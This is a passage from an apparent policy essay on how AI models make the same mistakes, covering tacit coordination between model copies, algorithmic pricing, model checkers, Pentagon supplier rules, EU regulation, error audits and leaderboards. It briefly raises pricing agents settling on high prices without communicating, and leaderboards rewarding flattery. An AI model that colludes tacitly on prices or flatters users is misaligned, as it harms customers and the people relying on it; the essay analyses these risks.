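| Give any valid answer | 14% | 58% | 36% |
| Match the partner | 31% | 72% | 52% |
| Differ from the partner | 4% | 27% | 8% |

The first row shows how similar models are by default, and the other rows show that they also adjust to incentives. When free to give any positive number, models chose 1 6% of the time. When they had to match a partner, they did so 79% of the time, presumably because 1 is an obvious number for both to pick. Many models' written reasoning also covered what the other player was likely to choose.

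Only the models in the second and third tasks were told to think thoroughly, which affects these comparisons. When Ballestero and colleagues added this instruction to the first task, the match rate fell to 45% for copies and 26% for all pairs. Trying to match therefore raised the match rate more than the table suggests, and trying to differ lowered it less. The models were capable of more variety, since two copies matched only 12% of the time when asked to list up to 100 valid answers and pick one at random. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may be better at differing.

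The ability to match without talking is useful when everyone wants the same outcome. Two agents that lose contact halfway through a job could both save their work under the obvious file name and find each other's results. But competing sellers are supposed to set prices separately. If each seller's agent can guess what the other will charge, both may settle on a high price without exchanging a message. Ballestero and colleagues raise this concern, although their tests used cities and colours, not prices.

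Similarity can also raise prices when no agent is trying to match another. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (Jo, Creel and colleagues, 2025) models two firms that sell the same product and use algorithms to decide which customers get a discount. Suppose three-quarters of customers would pay full price and the rest would buy only at a discount. A firm earns $2 on a full-price sale and $1 on a discounted one. Each algorithm classifies 80% of customers correctly. When the firms offer different prices to customers who would pay either, one in five of these customers pays the higher price without noticing the better offer.

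| | Independent errors | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Customers willing to pay full price who receive a discount offer | 36% | 20% |
| Customers who need a discount and receive an offer | 96% | 80% |
| Each firm's average profit per customer | $0.759 | $0.775 |

The algorithms are equally accurate in both columns, but customers do worse when the errors are identical, because if one firm wrongly withholds a discount, so does the other. Jo and colleagues prove that, as long as both firms follow their algorithms, more correlation always hurts customers. Firms benefit from it only if customers are sensitive enough to price. In this example, the firms would lose money from correlation if more than a third of customers overlooked the better offer.

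Jo and colleagues also show that a firm may choose a less accurate algorithm because it matches a rival's more closely. American law forbids competitors to agree on prices, but it generally allows them to choose the same algorithm independently because that algorithm works best. Similar algorithms could therefore raise prices without anyone breaking the law.

### When a shared answer is safe

Similarity is harmless, and often helpful, when the common answer is right. The simulated traders described earlier, for example, kept prices close to true value when their information was accurate. If all labs copied the best model's answers, users would benefit when it was right, but they would also all share its mistakes.

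When models give the same wrong answer, much of the harm depends on how long people have to correct it. If every model misreads a new tax rule in January, accountants can warn their clients before returns are due in April. But if agents acting on a shared error empty a bank of deposits within minutes, a correction an hour later won't save it. Some errors also last for years because nobody recognises them, and they are more likely to go unnoticed when the models agree.

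It also matters whether models act separately or check one another. Identical failures lower risk when an attacker needs only one of ten models to comply, but they are a serious weakness when a bank uses one model to approve payments and another to review them, because the second misses the same frauds as the first. The bank's ideal second model would be as skilled as the first, so that it could take over during an outage, but would make different mistakes.

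## What buyers, regulators and leaderboard operators can do

Most rules now in force deal with dependence on one supplier, but hardly any require someone to check whether different suppliers' models make the same mistakes.

| Status | Measure | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| In force | Contract terms that make it easier to leave a supplier | US federal agencies |
| In force | Rules on reliance on critical technology suppliers | EU and UK financial authorities |
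| In force | Published summaries of training data | Developers that sell models in the EU |
| Proposed | A wider legal definition of systemic risk | EU lawmakers |
| Proposed | Rankings that give large minorities of voters a model they like | Leaderboard operators |
| Untested | Audits of shared errors across labs | Regulators |
| Untested | Public funding for models that make different mistakes | Governments |

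### Choosing a second model

A buyer that adds a second lab's model may gain little protection against errors. Suppose an insurer uses model A to decide whether claims are covered, and A is wrong on 10% of them. The insurer can add model B, which is also wrong on 10%, or model C, which is wrong on 14%. It will accept answers the two models agree on and send the other claims to a person. A and B are both wrong on 6% of claims, while A and C are both wrong on only 2%, so the insurer would accept fewer wrong answers with C even though C is less accurate than B.

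When there are only two possible answers, two models that are both wrong must agree, so nobody notices the error. They disagree only when exactly one of them is wrong:

disagreements = (A's errors − joint errors) + (second model's errors − joint errors)

| Per 1,000 claims | A alone | A with B | A with C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undetected errors | 100 | 60 | 20 |
| Claims sent to a person | 0 | 80 | 200 |

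B is more accurate than C, and a leaderboard would rank it higher. But C leaves only a third as many undetected errors, though it requires 120 more reviews. Those reviews catch 40 more errors, or one for every three reviews. If a review costs $20, C is the better choice whenever an undetected error costs more than $60 on average. This assumes that the reviewers are always right. If they decide one in ten of the disputed claims wrongly, 40 errors get through with C and 68 with B, and the break-even point rises to about $86.

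The insurer has to measure the 6% and the 2% on its own claims. Public benchmarks can't supply them, because the overlap between two models' errors depends on the task. The insurer needs past claims whose correct answers came from something other than a model, such as the result of an appeal. If staff decided the old claims with model A's help, the records may contain A's mistakes as correct answers, and the test will miss them. Both models should receive the instructions and documents they would get in actual use.

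The test needs several hundred cases. With 100 claims, the insurer would expect 6 joint errors for one pair and 2 for the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 500, it would expect 30 and 10. Even then, 10 joint errors in 500 claims are compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 3.7%. Rare but expensive cases, such as very large claims, need a separate test, and the insurer should repeat both tests when either lab updates its model. If the task has more than two possible answers, only identical wrong answers count as undetected, because two different wrong answers still trigger a review.

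Before any testing, a buyer can rule out some poor choices by asking which base model a product uses, where it runs, and whether its maker trained it on another lab's outputs. Separate brands are little guarantee of different errors, since text-unicorn and Palmyra X v3 made almost identical ones.

### Fallback plans and checks without AI

The insurer may also want its second model, C, as a backup, but if A goes offline, no other model checks C's work, and undetected errors rise from 20 per 1,000 claims to 140. A fallback plan therefore needs more than a second contract, such as extra reviewers, a third model or a list of decisions that can wait.

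Switching is also much faster if the buyer has prepared for it. The buyer should keep its own copies of prompts, test cases, past results and any examples it used to adapt the model, in a form that works with other labs' models. It can send perhaps 5% of its ordinary work to the backup all year, so that staff find problems before an emergency. This costs little, though it doesn't test whether the backup's lab could cope if all of A's customers switched at once.

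Even if the insurer uses both A and C, 20 errors per 1,000 claims go undetected. The insurer can estimate this number by having people recheck a random sample of the claims on which the models agree. A and C agree on 800 of every 1,000 claims, and a 5% sample of those would contain about one error. One error is too few to estimate the rate, but an insurer that handles 1,000 claims a week would find about 50 in a year, enough to notice a sharp rise in the rate.

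Checks that don't use AI are valuable because they are unlikely to fail for the same reasons as a language model. A bank can phone a customer before it pays a new account, and an ordinary program can check that an invoice adds up. Even a check that catches only half of the insurer's remaining errors would help as much as switching to a pair of models with half the joint error rate.

### The US defence department's suppliers

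The US defence department, which now calls itself the Department of War, has learnt that contracts with several labs don't guarantee several working models. *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) reports that the department made awards to Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025. Yet Emil Michael, the department's head of research and engineering, later said that it had been "solely reliant on one model". *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Michael called this a mistake regardless of any dispute, because the lab that made the model might have fallen behind its rivals.

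The model was Anthropic's Claude. The company refused to let the department use it for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and in February 2026 the department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and began to remove its products. By 10 September, more than six months later, the department had moved about 90% of its classified work to other models, according to Michael. It might have moved faster in an emergency than in this planned removal, but the suspension of Fable 5 in June lasted only two weeks.

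Outside observers are less sure that the move has succeeded. In late October, Toh and Mullins (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that it was still unclear whether the department had found an adequate replacement. They link to news reports from March about its difficulties in removing Claude. Michael's figure is more recent, but he was defending the department's decision.

The Department of War now has more AI suppliers, though Anthropic is not among them. *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies* names eight for its classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that Google's Gemini was the only model from a major lab on GenAI.mil, a platform for more than 3 million staff and contractors, from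 December 2025 until ChatGPT and Grok joined it on 31 August. A California judge ruled against the department over Anthropic's exclusion in August, but on 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the company's designation as a supply chain risk under a different law, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. The department can therefore keep Claude out for now, while Anthropic considers a further challenge.

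Eight companies may provide fewer than eight independent models, because Amazon Web Services and Oracle mainly rent out computing and Microsoft has long sold OpenAI's models. Michael said that the models have different strengths, and that users of one military system preferred the newer ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster than both. These are differences in quality and speed, and the department has published nothing on whether the models make different mistakes.

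Anthropic's removal may also have helped lesser-known developers. *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026) reported that generals and investors were suddenly calling small defence AI companies. That could increase variety, unless these companies build on the same few large models.

### What the department asks of every model

The Department of War's purchasing rules may matter more for model similarity than how many suppliers it has. In a strategy memo of 9 January, the department set requirements that apply to all its suppliers (Department of War, 2026).

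| Requirement | Likely effect on differences between models |
|---|---|
| Systems whose components outsiders can replace | Makes switching easier without requiring similar answers |
| New models in use within 30 days of public release | Favours the leading labs and leaves little time to test joint errors |
| Contracts that allow "any lawful use" | Removes differences in what labs permit |
| Benchmarks for "objectivity" | Gives every lab the same target |

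Only the requirement for replaceable components clearly helps preserve variety. It standardises the connections between a model and other software, so very different models can work with the same software.

The "any lawful use" clause does the opposite for usage policies. Defense One (2026) explains that a use of AI now has to meet only the legal standard that the department applies to force in general. A lab that wants stricter limits must give them up or lose the business, as Anthropic did. Toh and Mullins quote Michael's answer that one company shouldn't control the military's rules and policies. Even if that argument is right, the clause makes suppliers more alike.

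A buyer that presses labs on contract terms can also press them on how their models behave. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a contract document in which the department asked for a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that the document was a draft, that it rejected this wording and that the signed contract leaves it out. A government lawyer first told The Intercept, which had obtained the document, that it was the final version, then withdrew the statement. The document is therefore good evidence of what the department wanted, but not of what OpenAI agreed to build. If all the department's suppliers provided such versions, it would lose one possible benefit of using several suppliers, which is that a refusal from one model can be a warning that an order is mistaken.

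The objectivity benchmarks also raise a measurement problem. A critic quoted in R Street's *Tech leader* asks what objectivity would mean when a model assesses an adversary's intentions. If the department writes one answer key for such questions and buys only models that score well on it, every lab has a reason to adopt the key's judgements, including any that are wrong. The memo gave officials 90 days to write the benchmarks. How much the benchmarks make models more alike will depend on whether they test checkable facts or contested opinions.

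A Senate bill would create new reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). Those reports would be an obvious place for each contractor to disclose which base models and data suppliers it uses.

### Lock-in and neutrality in other federal purchases

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the main rules on vendor dependence for most federal purchases outside national security. Its *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) warns agencies against costly dependence on a single vendor. According to JD Supra, a publisher of law firm commentary, it recommends contract terms on knowledge transfer, licensing, clear pricing and the ability to move data and models elsewhere. The rules have covered new AI solicitations since 1 October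 2025, according to Centre Law Group's *Current OMB Requirements for Federal AI Use and Procurement*.

Such terms reduce the cost of leaving a supplier without pushing models to answer alike. When the agency reaches a closed model over the internet, "model portability" in practice means that it can take its data, prompts and tests with it, but not the model. The terms also don't require the agency to check that a replacement makes different mistakes. The National Law Review notes that contracts must let agencies monitor and evaluate a system regularly, so an agency would probably have the right to test whether models make the same mistakes.

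According to Centre Law Group, the same rules also give preference to AI developed in the United States. This narrows the choice of models and could exclude some that differ most from the leading American ones. However, the writing style of Moonshot's Kimi K3 suggests that foreign models aren't always distinctive.

A July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful when people ask for facts and to be ideologically neutral. If every lab trained its model to avoid taking sides, their answers to political questions would become more alike. But the order leaves more room for difference than a single benchmark would. It directs officials to avoid being too prescriptive, to let vendors comply in different ways, and to accept a model's instructions or test results as disclosure of any ideological judgements.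 The order also has little bearing on most errors that models share, such as a wrong dose or a misread contract.

### Rules for one model and risks across many

Careful buyers can't solve the whole problem. If every insurer chooses A and C, the same 2% of claims will go wrong at every company, as with the banks that all averaged the same five valuations. No insurer has a reason to account for the harm from these shared errors, so regulators have to.

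The EU's AI Act regulates "systemic risk" mostly one model at a time. As Hacker and colleagues explain, it presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and it places heavier duties on the developer of each model that qualifies. The act defines systemic risk as risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models. Hacker and colleagues reluctantly conclude that a risk counts as systemic under the act only if it is significantly greater in the most advanced models than in others.

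That definition fits correlated errors poorly. If old and new models all make the same mistake, it is widespread but not specific to the most advanced models. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models share a larger fraction of their errors. This could support an argument that the risk grows with capability, but question difficulty may explain much of the result.

The act's code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, names four specific risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Developers must also look for other risks through a structured process, so a developer could choose to examine errors that its model shares with rivals' models, and could buy access to those models to test for them. But Hacker and colleagues identify no duty to do so, and a single lab cannot remove an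 overlap that involves five others.

Hacker and colleagues treat correlated failures across several models as a separate level of systemic risk, alongside failures of one widely used model and failures that arise when platforms or institutions adopt AI. They propose that the EU stop tying systemic risk to the most advanced models and require assessments to cover collective harms. This would let regulators consider shared errors, but it would not by itself produce measurements of them.

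Financial regulators already look beyond individual firms, but they concentrate on suppliers. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, banks and insurers must keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers, plan how to leave the important ones, and consider before signing whether a supplier would be hard to replace. European authorities can also designate critical suppliers and oversee them directly. Their first list, in November 2025, included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The UK's regime for critical third parties also began in January 2025. It allows the Treasury to designate suppliers whose failure could threaten financial stability, and regulators can then hold them to resilience rules.

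These rules suit outages, such as the Cloudflare failure or the suspension of Fable 5. They would miss errors that rival labs' models share. If five labs each served a fifth of the banks, the market would pass a concentration test even if all five models misjudged the same borrowers. Focusing on suppliers first is still reasonable, because supplier failures have repeatedly disrupted AI services, while nobody has documented a large disaster caused by errors shared between labs.

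### Auditing shared errors

A correlation audit would fill this gap. A regulator would collect cases with known outcomes, such as old loan applications, keep them secret, run every widely used model on them and count how often the models are wrong on the same cases. No regulator seems to require such an audit yet. Finding reliable outcomes would cost much more than running the models. The EU's registers of technology contracts could help show which models financial firms use if supervisors recorded the underlying model as well as the vendor.

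The audit should weight models by their use, because average accuracy can't show how many banks misjudge the same applications. Suppose 40% of banks use model A, 35% use B and 25% use C. If A and B are both wrong on the same 6% of applications, at least 75% of banks misjudge those applications.

Regulators would have to choose their baseline for comparison carefully. Jo and colleagues showed that a flexible enough correction for difficulty can make any pattern of errors look independent. An audit of harm can avoid much of this problem by reporting the raw joint error rate, because the harm is the same whatever caused the overlap. The correction matters only if the regulator also wants to attribute the overlap to competition.

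It is less clear how a regulator should respond to a bad result. The regulator could order some banks to change models, but an order to use a less accurate model would be hard to defend. A milder response would be to tell all banks which kinds of application most models misjudge and require a person to review those applications. This works only if the reviewers don't make the same mistakes as the models, which the audit could also test.

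Disclosure would cost less and would help auditors decide which pairs of models to examine. The AI Act already requires some of it. Since August 2025, developers have had to publish a summary of the content used to train new general-purpose models, and those with older models have until August 2027. The European Commission's template covers AI-generated data and which general-purpose models produced it, so the summaries should reveal some distillation. But a lab that broke a rival's terms of use has an obvious reason to leave this out. The summary is also meant largely to help copyright holders, who care much more about whose work a lab copied than about who rated its model's answers.

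Labs would resist publishing who supplies their data and what they buy, because their orders reveal their plans, but they could give this information to a regulator in confidence. Sharing a supplier only suggests that two models may fail together, since they may learn different things from it. An audit would still have to find out whether they do fail together.

### Training models to make different mistakes

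Regulators may not be able to rely on labs to train models that err differently. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) proves some limits on this for programs that give yes-or-no answers. In its setting, several firms train their models on the same dataset, and an applicant loses out completely only if every model wrongly says no. Whether extra models help depends on where the mistakes come from.

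Some mistakes come from chance events in training, such as the order in which a model sees its examples. Training again on the same data can remove these. Let q be the chance that one model is wrong about a particular applicant. Let ρ be a limit on how often the answer changes when a developer repeats the training with the same random choices but a fresh sample of data. Cohen and colleagues prove that if q is below one half, the chance that k models trained on the same data are all wrong about the applicant is at most

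(2q + √ρ)^k

This holds for at least a share 1 − √ρ of the datasets that the developer might have drawn. If q is 10% and ρ is 1%, three models are all wrong at most 2.7% of the time, for at least 90% of datasets. A training method that gives stable answers leads to variety because the data hardly affect the answer. The random choices must therefore explain most of the mistakes, and those choices are made anew for each model.

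Other mistakes come from gaps in the data, which extra training runs can't fill. Suppose one applicant in 1,000 belongs to a qualified group with an unusual work history, and the dataset contains 1,000 past applicants. The chance that it includes nobody from the group is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If it includes nobody, no model can learn from the data that these applicants are qualified, whether the developer trains three models or 300.

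| Past applicants in the data | Chance that the group is missing |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 37% |
| 3,000 | 5% |
| 4,600 | 1% |

Cohen and colleagues prove that in the worst case nothing can replace this extra data. The dataset has to grow in proportion to log(1/γ) to bring the chance that all the models fail down to a small number γ.

Rival labs train their models separately, so mistakes that depend on chance should already differ between them. Many of the errors they share probably come from common gaps in data or from questions that are hard for any model. If so, asking labs to randomise training more would do little, and the remedy would be to collect different data.

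The stable training method also needs a lot of data, and the amount grows at least roughly with 1/ρ². Cohen and colleagues say that giving each model its own data is usually more practical. In one simplified setting they describe, two models trained on separate halves of a dataset have a better guarantee against joint failure than one model trained on all of it and used twice. However, a model trained on half the data may be less accurate on its own. The proofs cover simple classifiers. Cohen and colleagues leave generative models and training that directly penalises shared errors to future work.

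### Public money and common safety standards

Governments could pay for models that commercial labs have no reason to build. Public institutions can train large language models, as Switzerland's public universities and national supercomputing centre did with Apertus, an open model released in 2025. Its developers aimed for openness and wide language coverage, however, and a public model trained on the same web text as other models may well repeat their errors.

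A distinctive model also has to be fairly accurate. Suppose a public model's errors are independent of model A's, but it is wrong on 30% of the insurer's claims. Used as a checker, it would leave 3% of claims with undetected errors, half as many as B. But it would send 34% of claims to a person, compared with 8% for B, and few insurers would pay for that. If the proofs of Cohen and colleagues are a guide, public money might do more good if spent on new data about people and problems that existing sources neglect. If every lab used the new data, models could become more similar but make fewer mistakes, which would be a worthwhile tradeoff.

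Common safety standards could also make models' remaining weaknesses more alike. If every lab must pass the same 1,000 test prompts, each will fix the weaknesses those prompts reveal, and the ones that remain will tend to be those the test misses. Knight and Leveson suspected something similar when their 27 programs had passed acceptance tests but still failed on the same inputs. There seems to be no direct evidence of this effect in language models.

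Weak or inconsistent standards would make misuse easier, since an attacker needs only one model that complies with a dangerous request. Regulators can reduce the conflict between common standards and model diversity by setting the required result and letting each lab build its own safeguards. They could, for example, require every model to refuse 99% of dangerous requests and test this with secret prompts that change often. Requiring every lab to install the same filter would be simpler to enforce, but it would give every model the same weakness.

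### What a leaderboard could reward

Leaderboard operators can change labs' incentives without any new law. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) makes the most developed proposal, which is that the top of a ranking should include something for every large group of users. Its criterion, *local stability*, requires that no more than 1/k of users prefer any single model outside the top k to every model in it.

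In the paper's example, 60% of users rank six models a, b, c, d, e, f, and the other 40% rank them in reverse order. An ordinary arena puts a, b and c in the top three. But the 40% prefer f to all three, and they are more than the one third of users that local stability allows, so f should be in the top three.

The ordinary method can't detect this problem because it doesn't track which votes came from the same person. Haghtalab and colleagues construct a second population with ten kinds of user whose pairwise votes add up to the same totals. Every user's favourite in that population is a, b or c, so the usual top three serves everyone well. To tell the two populations apart, an arena has to collect several votes from each person and link them.

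Their method first picks models that satisfy many users, then repeatedly looks for models that suit the people it hasn't satisfied. They tested it on simulated users based on LMArena votes, with 20 leading models and one cluster of users for each of the 20 largest prompt categories. The new rankings always followed the rule. The ordinary ranking broke it for the top four and the top five when users within a cluster had very similar tastes, only for the top five when their tastes were more varied, and not at all when their tastes were most varied.

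These results are promising but limited. Real people don't divide neatly by type of prompt, since the same person may ask for both code and poems. The mathematical guarantee is also much weaker than the simulated performance. For a full ranking, the proof allows a group at least 64 times larger than 1/k to be left out, so it guarantees nothing for lists shorter than 64 models. The method must also choose each person's next comparison based on earlier answers, so an arena can't simply apply it to the votes it already has. The number of votes needed from each person grows at least in proportion to the length of the list, and many visitors may not stay long enough to cast them all.

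If an arena adopted it, a lab could reach the top five by greatly pleasing just over 20% of users instead of mildly pleasing the majority. That would weaken the incentive to build a model like everyone else's. But it would reward a model just as much for flattering a fifth of users or never refusing their requests. It would also protect only differences in taste, so the models on the list could still share many errors. Nobody has tested how labs would respond.

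Weighted win rate, which multiplies a model's chance of being chosen by the value of its answers, has a more basic practical problem. The ranking depends on where zero value lies, and Arena votes can't determine that because they show only differences between models. Adding 100 points to every rating changes none of the predicted votes. Suppose users choose model X 60% of the time and rate its answers 7 out of 10, while they choose Y 40% of the time and rate its answers 9. X ranks first, with 4.2 to Y's 3.6. If we subtract 5 from both ratings, the difference between them stays the same, but Y ranks first, with 1.6 to X's 1.2.

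| What counts as worthless | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| A rating of 0 | 0.6 × 7 = 4.2 | 0.4 × 9 = 3.6 |
| A rating of 5 | 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 | 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 |

X leads on one scale and Y on the other, even though users' preferences are the same. Measuring outcomes with a natural zero, such as hours of work saved or money earned, would avoid this problem. This is possible for some coding and business tasks, but hardly for a conversation about a novel. An operator could start with tasks where people already measure such outcomes.

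Giving every model the same tuning before a fixed benchmark would reduce the reward for narrow preparation, but it wouldn't reward a model for avoiding its rivals' mistakes. Operators could do that more simply by publishing every model's answer to every question, as the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues studied did, and reporting how many of a rival's mistakes each model gets right. In the earlier example of two models that both score 80 out of 100, this count would be 16 out of 20 for the independent pair and 8 out of 20 for the correlated pair. A buyer who already uses one of the models could then see which other model would be the better checker.

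A lab can't raise this score by giving unusual wrong answers. It could train its model on the questions that the market leader gets wrong, but users would benefit if the model really learnt to answer that kind of question. Publishing the answers makes the test easier to memorise, so the operator would regularly need fresh questions. The operator would also need a carefully checked answer key.
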